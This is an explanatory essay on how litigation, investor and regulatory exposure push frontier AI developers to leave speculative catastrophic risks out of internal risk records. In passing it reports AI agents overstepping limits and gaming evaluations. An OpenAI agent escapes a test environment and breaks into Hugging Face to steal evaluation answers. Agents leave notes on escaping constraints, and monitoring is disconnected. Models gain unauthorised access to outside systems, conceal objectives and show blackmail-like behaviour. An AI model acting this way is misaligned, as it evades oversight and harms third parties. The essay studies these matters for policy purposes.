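# Incentives against writing speculative catastrophic risks into corporate AI risk records

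## What an AI risk record is and who may read it

An AI risk record is an internal document in which a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, lists what could go wrong with its models, how likely and how severe each harm would be, and what the company is doing about it. The usual forms are hazard logs and risk registers. Many entries concern familiar problems such as leaked user data or bad medical advice, but others concern catastrophes that have never happened and that nobody can yet prove or measure. Those entries are awkward to write because a document meant for colleagues may later reach a plaintiff's lawyer, a regulator, an investor or a reporter.

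Suppose a safety researcher wants to add this one:

> A model used in our safety research may conceal its objectives. Evidence: two ambiguous test results. Likelihood: not estimated.

The entry is useful to the researcher's colleagues because it makes clear how thin the evidence is and gives someone a reason to run a third test. But if a model does serious harm some years later, a jury may see the entry as proof that the company suspected its model of deception and carried on. A researcher who foresees this has a reason to soften the entry, mention the worry in conversation instead, or write nothing.

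### What the record is for

Safety engineers settled the purpose of these documents long before AI companies needed them. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure from the British Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, is one of the fuller accounts. It suggests a log in five parts: a description of the system and of the scales for severity and probability, a list of possible accidents with the events that would lead to each, a list of hazards with the action planned against them, a statement of the overall level of risk, and a journal of how the log was developed. When a team finds a hazard, it traces how the hazard could lead to an accident, assesses the risk and agrees on a control. It then names an owner for the control rather than for the hazard, because one hazard may need a design change from the contractor and a training course from somebody else. The entry stays open until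 the team has confirmed every action. American military practice is similar. AcqNotes' *Element 2 Identify and Document Hazards*, a guide to US defence procurement, lists the status of each hazard and the formal acceptance of risk among the fields of a hazard tracking system.

The British log covers hazards that "could conceivably happen", with or without a precedent, and nobody should delete an entry. If the team decides that a hazard is not credible, it closes the entry and records its reasons. Years later, an investigator or an engineer on a similar project can see what the team decided and why. ASEMS warns that the log could also come up in legal proceedings, where lawyers may read it, and therefore advises keeping it accurate, attributable, up to date and complete.

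In a log run this way, someone would be responsible for the third test for the sample entry, and a committee would review the entry regularly. Without the entry, nobody is responsible for the test, and a new employee who gets another ambiguous result has nothing to compare it with. The executive who approves the next release does not know about the suspicion, and outsiders who read the log cannot tell whether the company left the worry out or never had it.

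*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear industry, before the 2011 Fukushima accident, practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formally correct procedures. The case shows the harm that omission can do, but it offers little evidence on whether fear of lawsuits causes omission, because the fault lay in how the industry governed itself.

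### What makes a risk speculative

A speculative risk is a possible harm with no past incident, weak evidence of how it would happen and no defensible probability. "Speculative" describes the evidence, not how bad the harm would be or how carefully the person who raised it was thinking.

Liver damage from a new drug is a good contrast, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use it. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, laboratory tests detect it, and trials usually produce enough cases for statistics. What remains to find out is how often this drug causes it at this dose. Insurers write the general problem as a sum:

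total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of harmful events in a period and each Z is the loss from one of them. Analysts can estimate both from data for liver damage, but for the sample entry they have no events to count, and they cannot put a range on Z until someone specifies what the model would do with its concealed objectives.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those already observed, those imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst can quantify the risk of an unprecedented event only after somebody has described it, so Carpenter's group proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a team of insurance underwriters price them. There is a precedent in US terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner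 in Atlanta. The physics of such a bomb is well understood, though, and there is no comparable science of AI models with hidden goals. The sample entry is a first, poor description of an event, and nobody can start estimating the risk until someone writes that description down.

Frontier developers have many risks of this kind. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give several reasons:

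- Databases of past AI incidents rest largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent whatever drew public attention.
- Many safety controls are too new to have a track record.
- Tests measure what a model can do, which is different from how likely it is to cause harm.
- Many harms appear only after other firms have built the model into their products.
- For loss of control, the family of risks to which the sample entry belongs, there are no relevant historical data at all.

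Real assessments already somewhat resemble the sample entry. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Forms can make such entries harder to write, even when no lawyer is involved. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the chipmaker NVIDIA's method, which gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64. The score is the product of three ratings from 1 to 4, for frequency, severity, and how hard the hazard is to detect and predict. The lowest frequency rating is "very low probability", and there is no option for "not estimated". Such scores can suggest more precision than anyone has. The document's worked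 example scores disinformation at 49, which no combination of its published ratings can produce.

Simkin and colleagues recognise the problem. They write that a repository of hazards built from sources such as incident reports suits a model with known uses, but that frontier models also call for attention to "speculative risks that may or may not be present". They then list cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and discrimination. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA 10% for justifying its exclusions, because NVIDIA's framework gives no reason for omitting loss of control. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, which may fully explain the omission. Still, the framework had no obvious heading for the sample entry.

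### What companies publish and what they keep

The internal register is a working document and normally stays inside the company. Safety frameworks are public and set out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. A model report, often called a "system card", comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report some safety information to officials.

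Periodic risk reports are newer and come closest to a published risk record. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic issues one every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, present the evidence for each model, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and say whether the benefits justify that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report and internal feedback on it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text, and other staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version. The public version may leave out more, though the company promises to disclose that each redaction exists. If a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions, an outside reviewer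 must see a fuller version.

The policy lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction. The list doesn't include fear of litigation, but it is explicitly open-ended. The first of these reports, which Anthropic published in 2026, covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", and the title of one appendix is redacted.

A speculative risk can therefore be left out either when someone decides what to write or when someone decides what to publish. It is very hard for outsiders to tell which happened. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. The board and staff can still read the full text when a risk is redacted for publication, but that text won't include a risk that nobody wrote down.

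### Four outside readers

Plaintiffs get the record through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, including internal ones. A plaintiff doesn't need to know that the sample entry exists, because a request for everything about deceptive behaviour in the model would cover it. The entry could then be evidence of notice, meaning that the company knew of a danger before the harm happened. It could also support a claim for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish conduct such as conscious disregard of a known danger. The lawyers would dispute whether two ambiguous results amount to knowledge. Seminar papers from the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation (2012) warn that even "ill-considered musings" in internal e-mails and memoranda can turn a case against a company.

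A regulator can obtain a company's documents without a lawsuit, either by demanding them under a statute or by receiving filings the law requires.

Investors normally see a company's filings but not the internal risk record behind them. US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their material risks in prospectuses and annual reports, in warnings called risk factors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that 43% of the companies it studied described AI as a material risk, often in vague or boilerplate language. A shareholder who later obtains the internal record can compare it with the filing. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus has made this comparison possible for a frontier developer.

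The press and the public depend mostly on leaks, whistleblowers and court exhibits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends clear protection for whistleblowers as one way to learn what developers do not disclose. If 200 employees can read a company's full record, any of them can object to a misleading public version, but any of them could also leak the full one.

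Some legal rules keep a record away from these readers or limit what they can do with it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because litigation is expected. According to KJK's *Confidentiality, Privilege and Work Product* (2026), whether either applies depends on a lawyer's role in creating the document, and sending a finished analysis to counsel does not turn it into work product. The sample entry, which a researcher wrote to get another test run, would probably have neither protection. The crime-fraud exception removes privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct.

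A safe harbour protects a party from a stated consequence if the party meets stated conditions. A legislature could, for instance, bar plaintiffs from using a register entry to prove notice if the company logged the risk promptly and followed it up. A liability shield is a much bigger concession, because it protects the company from being sued for the harm itself. In AI policy, "safe harbour" often means protection for outside researchers and auditors, as in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

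### Two opposed views

Some lawyers see creating a record as a risk in itself. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, an article for in-house lawyers, writes that "record creation is consequential". Many guides build on this premise, including FindLaw's *Safe Communication*, which covers how to create corporate documents that minimise litigation risk. The reasoning is most tempting for a speculative risk, because the company would be giving a future opponent a sentence to quote about a worry that it can neither confirm nor fix. The result may be a chilling effect, a fall in candid writing or research caused by fear of how others will use it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that companies will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them.

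Others hold that leaving risks unrecorded is more dangerous, both for the company and for everyone else. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, citing research in the nuclear industry with judges, attorneys and insurers. Even guidance for corporate lawyers partly supports this view. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC) describes a supply dispute in which the supplier had e-mailed summaries of every important call, while the other company had few documents and many of its key employees had left by the time of the lawsuit.

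The supplier's e-mails helped it because they contained its account of events that had already happened. The sample entry may not help the company that wrote it in the same way, because it records a suspicion and, so far, no response. The legal risk depends largely on whether courts treat such an entry as a sign of care or as an admission, and on how often internal documents decide cases or raise awards. Whether engineers write less when they expect hostile readers is a separate question. If they do, a remedy still has to be chosen. Privilege would hide the entry, a safe harbour would limit its use, and a legal duty to keep records would remove the option of leaving it out.

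## Why a written risk can make a damages claim harder to defend

A defence lawyer who advises engineers to write less is worried about future lawsuits. Suppose the researcher does log the entry about a model that may conceal its objectives. A colleague runs a third test, which is also ambiguous, and the company releases the model. Three years later, a power company's copy of the model hides a string of faults from the operators, a blackout follows, and people die. Their families sue the developer. Nobody there lied or broke a rule, and the team took the worry more seriously than a rival that wrote nothing. The lawyer fears that the log entry has still left the developer in a weaker legal position than the rival.

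### From the database to the jury

Once a company reasonably expects litigation, even if no one has sued yet, it must keep any documents that may be relevant and suspend routine deletion that would destroy them. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to its own evaluation. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states sent OpenAI a formal demand to preserve 11 categories of material. One category was "any concerns, complaints, or recommendations relating to additional safeguards" in model testing, which would cover much of a risk register. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions. In federal court, if a company destroys electronic records to keep them from an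 opponent, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

Next, the plaintiffs ask for documents. The company can object that a request is irrelevant, out of proportion to the case or covered by privilege, but a request about a model's deception is plainly relevant if that model deceived its operators. In the Hugging Face matter, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI three weeks after the joint letter, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

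A risk left out of the register may still become evidence in a lawsuit if a researcher discusses it with a chatbot, because the chat log is also a written record. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to discuss a personal diary. Axios' *Musk-OpenAI case shows chatbot evidence risk* quotes a lawyer who expects chatbot logs to become the equivalent of such diaries in every major executive lawsuit within a decade.

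At the deposition, the plaintiffs' lawyer questions the researcher under oath before trial. The lawyer can ask whether the researcher wrote the entry, whether they thought the model might be hiding something, who read the entry, and whether anyone delayed the release. Short answers are enough to help the plaintiffs, but the researcher needs ten minutes to explain how such tests work before the answers help the company. A well-kept log also lists an owner for each action and a date for each review, so the lawyer can use it to find other people to question.

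The company may then try to keep the entry away from the jury. The rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, is little help, because an opponent can generally use what a company's employees wrote about their own work. A federal judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but a note written at the time about the behaviour that caused the harm is clearly valuable evidence. In the closing argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer can show jurors the entry and argue that the company suspected this behaviour, tested for it three times, never got a clean result, and sold the model. Defence lawyers know how persuasive such an argument can be from the Ford and General Motors fuel-tank memos and, more recently, the verdicts against Meta.

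### What the entry can prove

The entry's importance depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so its knowledge has little bearing on compensation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks US courts are unlikely to apply that rule to AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he expects that plaintiffs will have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

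A negligence claim requires a foreseeable harm and a breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The entry bears most directly on foreseeability. Without it, the company can argue that nobody in the field expected a model to hide faults from its operators, an argument that is harder to make once the company has to explain why its own researcher raised a similar possibility.

The entry is weaker evidence of breach. In Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, the right amount of care is the one that minimises

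x + p(x)h

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. A company that spends less than this amount is negligent. A court therefore needs some idea of p and of how far extra spending would have lowered it, and the entry contains neither.

If the court treats the model as a product, plaintiffs can also sue for failure to warn. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, limits one version of this duty to dangers that the seller knew about or should have known about through reasonable "skill and foresight" (quoted in Wagner, 1997, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*). To prove that a company should have known about a danger, plaintiffs need expert witnesses and an argument about the state of the science. If the company wrote the danger in its risk record, they can use the entry to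 try to prove that it actually knew, which is easier. The company will reply that its researcher had only a suspicion, and that it had no duty to warn customers of every suspicion.

Punitive damages depend on the company's state of mind. In California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, plaintiffs who rely on conscious disregard of safety must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for compensation. They must also tie the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent. A concern known only to two researchers would probably not meet that requirement, but a register entry that a release committee reviewed every month might. Such review makes a register useful, but it can also strengthen a plaintiff's case for punitive damages.

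### Why a speculative entry is awkward

If the sample entry were about a cracked valve, everybody would agree that the company should replace the valve, and a dated note that it had done so would be good evidence for the defence. But there is no agreed response to ambiguous tests for concealed objectives. The company could run more tests, delay the release, restrict what the model may do or cancel it. Whichever it chooses, the plaintiffs can look for an expert who will testify that a careful company would have done more.

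The lack of agreed practice hurts plaintiffs too, since they must prove that the company fell below a standard nobody has settled. But a candid entry can supply that standard. If the researcher had added "recommend five more tests before release" and the company had run only one, the plaintiffs would present the five tests as the minimum that the company's own expert thought safe.

Hindsight makes a written risk harder to defend. Jurors should ask how likely the harm looked when the company released the model, but they already know that it happened, so they can easily read "may conceal its objectives" as a prediction. Adding a probability may not help, because accepting a 1 in 1,000 risk can sound reckless in front of a bereaved family, even if the number sounded low in a planning meeting.

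The jury also sees an unrepresentative sample of the recorded risks. If a register holds 300 speculative risks and only one materialises, the trial will be about that one. The defence could offer the other 299 as proof that researchers log remote possibilities, but this would also show the jury 299 more ways the product might kill people, so few lawyers would want to do it.

### Casper's argument and the replies

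Stephen Casper, in the post *The 6D effect* (2023), accepts most of this account and welcomes part of it. "6D" stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Casper argues that companies avoid discussing risks in writing because it is hard to hold them liable without proof that they knew. A single e-mail about a danger can therefore push a company towards caution, since ignoring the danger then carries more legal risk. Casper thinks warnings from employees are especially powerful, and advises people at risky companies to insist on documenting discussions of dangers. He also recommends that safety-focused AI companies have an explicit policy of documenting every discussion of risk.

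The evidence in the post is thin. It consists of three cases in which companies allegedly ignored warnings (the Ford case, the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London and *Hardwick v. 3M*), and the post does not address how often a warning made no difference. Casper also misdescribes *Hardwick*, a suit over the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, as a ruling against a company that had known of the risks since the 1970s. A federal appeals court ordered the suit dismissed in November 2023 because the plaintiff had not plausibly traced the chemicals in the plaintiff's blood to the companies sued. Evidence of what a company knew is little use to a plaintiff who cannot connect that company to the harm.

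Readers of the post raised a different problem: a company may respond to the e-mail instead of the danger. An engineer for train systems wrote that someone had once noted in an e-mail that operators could blow a horn in a way that did not comply with regulations. According to the engineer, new trains now have louder horns, which annoy everyone who lives near the line and save no lives, so that the legal department can avoid arguing about the e-mail. This is one anonymous account, but it shows how a written worry can distort safety work. An AI company could likewise respond to the sample entry by adding a conspicuous but useless safeguard because it would look good in court.

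Other replies described the expense of defending claims that a company could win. One commenter had proposed by e-mail that an employer copy a database of internet domain owners in breach of the provider's terms, and believed the company could defend this. The legal department did not dispute the point, but asked the commenter to keep it off channels that an opponent could search, because proving it in court would cost money. The same commenter suggested that a company might pay $250,000 to settle a claim based on a harmless remark if explaining the remark at trial would cost millions. On this view, even an incorrect entry can be expensive if it resembles what somebody later alleges.

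A third anecdote is the closest to the sample entry. Colleagues were speculating by e-mail about what might go wrong. A company lawyer reminded them that an opponent could obtain the thread, and told them to follow the communication policy if anyone had direct knowledge of a genuine problem. Anyone who applied that rule strictly would leave out every speculative risk, because nobody has direct knowledge of a problem that is still speculative.

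The commenters disagreed about how much a company protects itself by keeping warnings out of writing. One pointed out that an engineer who warned the chief executive aloud can still testify to it, and that a company with a policy against written warnings would look very bad if it then complained that none existed. Another replied that managers will say they don't recall the conversation, and that lawyers often refuse such cases without documents. Both may be right about different trials, because the lack of a written record is a better defence when the people who heard the warning are loyal to the company, have forgotten it or are hard to find.

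### What the entry costs the company

Some invented figures illustrate the incentive. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 1,000, and that if it happens, the company may owe $2bn in compensation and a separate punitive award of $4bn. If the company had not recorded the risk, it would then have a 30% chance of owing the compensation and a 2% chance of owing the punitive award. Having recorded it would raise those chances to 45% and 10%.

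| | Chance of accident | Expected compensation after an accident | Expected punitive award after an accident | Expected cost before anything happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 1 in 1,000 | $0.60bn | $0.08bn | $0.68m |
| Entry, same risk | 1 in 1,000 | $0.90bn | $0.40bn | $1.30m |
| Entry, and the risk falls by a fifth | 0.8 in 1,000 | $0.90bn | $0.40bn | $1.04m |

The entry nearly doubles the expected cost, and slightly more than half of the increase comes from punitive damages. If the entry prompts work that makes the accident a fifth less likely, the company's expected cost is still $0.36m higher than if nobody had written anything, before it pays for the work. To break even, the company would have to cut the risk by about 48%, because 0.68 divided by 1.30 is roughly 0.52. That percentage would be the same if the original risk were higher or lower than 1 in 1,000.

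If the accident would do $10bn of harm in all, cutting its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 0.8 in 1,000 is worth $2m to society, before subtracting the cost of the work. A company that considers only its legal bill would turn down that benefit to save itself $0.36m.

The result is sensitive to the invented numbers. If the entry raises the two chances only to 35% and 4%, a 21% cut in the risk is enough to break even. The table also omits the company's losses from an accident other than damages, such as lost customers and staff. If those losses came to $1.8bn, writing the entry and cutting the risk by one-fifth would leave the company exactly as well off as writing nothing, and with larger losses it would gain by writing the entry. A frontier developer could easily lose $1.8bn in this way after a fatal accident. Finally, the 45% and 10% chances don't include any credit a jury might give the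 company for having acted on the entry. Such credit would lower both chances and could reverse the result.

### The incentive not to learn

A company can also avoid the entry by not running the tests that would lead to it. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to find out how dangerous their activities are. The company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk, so investigating can help it choose sensible precautions without increasing its liability. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, such as whether courts judge only the company's precautions or also its decision not to investigate.

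This is more optimistic than the table because it makes a different assumption about how courts find things out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), builds on Shavell's work and assumes that courts work perfectly and can verify how much care a company took. In the table, courts depend on documents, so a company is more likely to lose for the same conduct if someone wrote down a worry beforehand. If courts could reliably discover what a company knew without the entry, the company would gain nothing by leaving it out.

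Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that insurance can give companies another reason to stay ignorant, even with perfect courts. They assume that information is free and lowers the combined cost of accidents and precautions, yet a company may still prefer not to have it. A company that doesn't know whether its activity is safe or dangerous can buy insurance at a price that averages over both possibilities. If it investigates, it may learn that the activity is dangerous and face higher costs. A risk-averse company can value avoiding that gamble more than the better precautions the information would allow.

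Wagner's 1997 article on toxic chemicals is the classic legal account of the incentive to stay ignorant. At the time, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Wagner blames this partly on the rule that plaintiffs must prove causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure needs scientific studies to show that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do those studies, but they may give plaintiffs the evidence they lack. A manufacturer that does none will usually escape liability, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

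Some courts reward testing with a "state-of-the-art" defence, which protects a manufacturer from liability for dangers that the best science of the day could not have revealed. Wagner considers the defence unreliable because plaintiffs can often sue in a state that does not recognise it, and the standard is vague where it exists. If a jury decides that an otherwise good testing programme fell slightly short, the company loses its protection and the plaintiffs can still use the test results. Wagner also criticises Shavell's 1992 analysis for assuming that plaintiffs can get the information elsewhere. In a later article, Wagner (2004) adds that when the stakes are high, companies also invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

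The argument carries over to AI only in part. Wagner limits it to delayed harms with many possible causes, and notes that victims can more easily prove an immediate harm. A cyberattack or a blackout leaves logs, and the victims have some of them. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI. But according to the attorneys general, OpenAI determined that its own models were responsible, so the developer still supplied information the victim lacked. The comparison with chemicals is much closer for slower harms, such as a model that gradually distorts the advice it gives to millions of people, and a developer that never looked for such harms might be very hard to sue.

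Wagner also separates uncertainties that a company could resolve with reasonable research from those that no available experiment can resolve. A court could fairly blame a developer for skipping an affordable third test, but less easily for failing to determine whether a model has hidden goals if no existing test can do that. The sample entry does not make clear which kind the researcher faced.

### When the harm is too large to sue over

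The table assumes a company that can pay and victims who can sue. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when an injurer's assets are too small to cover the harm. If a company with $100bn in assets and insurance causes $1,000bn of damage, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the threat of damages gives it a reason to guard against only a tenth of the harm. Punitive damages add nothing once compensation has taken everything, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

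Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those who escape liability. An AI catastrophe could produce both. The developer might be bankrupt, investigators might be unable to establish whose model was responsible, and in the worst case no court would be functioning. In that worst case, the prospect of a lawsuit would deter almost nothing, with or without the entry. A purely self-interested company would have no reason to fear recording a risk that would destroy both the company and the courts, but Casper's e-mail would not make it more careful either.

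Legal pressure to leave out such entries therefore has to come from smaller cases. The sample entry could come up in a suit over a coding agent that deleted a customer's files and hid the deletion. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI already faced a dozen lawsuits over harms allegedly linked to ChatGPT. Each of these could lead to a request for internal records. A company might leave out a civilisation-scale risk because the entry would be embarrassing in a $5m case.

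Near misses can add to the pressure not to record risks, because an incident that does modest damage can turn older worries into evidence while the company is still solvent and the larger harm is still avoidable. The attorneys general argued that OpenAI had been "on notice" before the Hugging Face intrusion, citing press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

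Some suits do not depend on the company's ability to pay damages. Before a catastrophe happens, a plaintiff can seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. Nonprofits did this in November 2026 when they sued to halt the development of the most advanced models. The sample entry would be modest evidence for an injunction, because a court normally wants to see that the harm is likely and the entry does not estimate how likely it is. Courts could also order companies to investigate. The plaintiff in *Hardwick* wanted the manufacturers to pay for a panel of scientists, and *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) argues that liability rules should make companies research what they have chosen not to know.

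A company that stops testing its models will have fewer results to write down. The attorneys general told OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The demand was understandable, because an agent had escaped from one of these evaluations, but developers also use them to learn what their models can do.

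## How investors, regulators and reporters add to the cost of writing

A risk record can cost a company money before any model has hurt anyone. If a publicly traded developer's share price falls, investors may sue, and their lawyers will compare the sample entry with what the company told investors. A regulator who reads the entry may demand more tests, and a reporter who obtains it can write a headline about an AI that hides its intentions. Fear of regulators and reporters mostly discourages companies from writing such entries, but investors can also punish a company for telling them too little.

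### What a company owes its investors

A company that offers shares to the American public for the first time files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the form is a prospectus for buyers, which must describe the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". The company's later quarterly reports must include any material changes to those factors.

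A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude. Nobody can give a probability for the sample entry, but the magnitude could be the whole value of the company. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a company worth $1,000bn is an expected loss of $1bn. A lawyer who can't tell whether such a risk is material will usually disclose it.

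Leaving it out can be expensive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to buyers if its registration statement contains a material untruth, omits a material fact that the rules require, or omits one without which the rest would mislead. The buyers don't have to prove that the company was dishonest or even careless. Their damages are roughly

(price paid − price when they sue or sell) × number of shares

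where the price paid cannot count for more than the offering price. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If they sold at $74 and fell to $50 over something the company should have disclosed, the claim could reach $24 × 825 million, or $19.8bn. The company could reduce that by proving that part of the fall had other causes, and most such suits settle for far less. Even so, the theoretical maximum is more than three times the $6bn at stake in the invented blackout case.

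The company's directors and the banks that underwrite its shares have a defence that the company itself lacks. They escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the prospectus. They therefore have a reason to ask for the risk register before the offering and to want it complete, since a bank that received an incomplete one would have less evidence to show a court. Few other people outside a safety team have a financial interest in a full record.

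### When "may" becomes "has"

A company that lists a risk can still mislead investors by describing it as hypothetical after it has happened. In March 2018, Google's staff found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside app developers for about three years. Legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention and comparisons with Facebook's troubles. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which described security failures as things that could happen.

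In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, let the shareholders' suit go ahead. It held that a warning that something could happen may mislead if it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350m. The memo helped the shareholders because it suggested that executives knew about the fault and had a motive to keep quiet.

The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook argued that a past misuse with no known effect on its business did not make the warning false. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands. The Sixth Circuit has been much more favorable to companies,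 treating risk factors as statements about the future only.

These rulings matter least while a risk is still speculative. If a prospectus warns that models may conceal their objectives, and the internal register contains two ambiguous test results, "may" is fair. If a third test gives a clear result, the same warning becomes a half-truth, and a well-kept register will show the date that happened. Investors' lawyers will look for that date. Without a register, they would have to reconstruct it from emails and chat logs, which takes longer and sometimes fails.

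Courts give statements of opinion more latitude. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sentence such as "we believe our conduct is lawful" can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that belief. But it added that investors expect there to be some evidence against any opinion a company states. Its example was a junior lawyer who doubted the legality of a practice that six senior colleagues had approved. The sample entry closely resembles that lawyer's doubts. This suggests that a company could record the entry, explain in the register why senior staff disagreed, and still tell investors that it believes its safeguards are adequate.

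Silence is sometimes safer than a partial account. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over a half-truth but not over a pure omission. A listed company might therefore conclude that it should say nothing about concealed objectives. That option isn't available in a registration statement, because section 11 expressly covers the omission of required facts.

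### Why a prospectus rewards long lists

Since 1995, a federal safe harbour has protected companies' forecasts from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and includes meaningful warnings with them. Congress excluded initial public offerings, although the SEC can make exemptions by rule. A company going public has to rely on an older doctrine made by judges, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Under both rules, written warnings protect the company because investors can hardly complain about a risk that the prospectus described, and specific warnings protect it better than boilerplate.

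The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It also said that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail.

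One passage in Anthropic's S-1 is very close to the sample entry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviours, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. The company also warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more damage than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic therefore made public a worry that a cautious lawyer might strike from an internal log.

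Anthropic disclosed some actual incidents as well as possible risks. It said that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, by Mills's account, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. After *Alphabet*, a prospectus that described such intrusions only as a possibility would have exposed the company to a lawsuit.

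A change between drafts shows the same pressure on a more speculative subject. Anthropic's first version warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its development until after the event. Zinner (2026) compared the versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found that, a week later, the company added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. Nobody outside has explained the edit, which could have come from the company's lawyers or from SEC staff, who usually publish their correspondence with a company some weeks after an offering. Whoever asked for it, this is the change that the Ninth Circuit's cases call for.

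### What Anthropic's own staff had said

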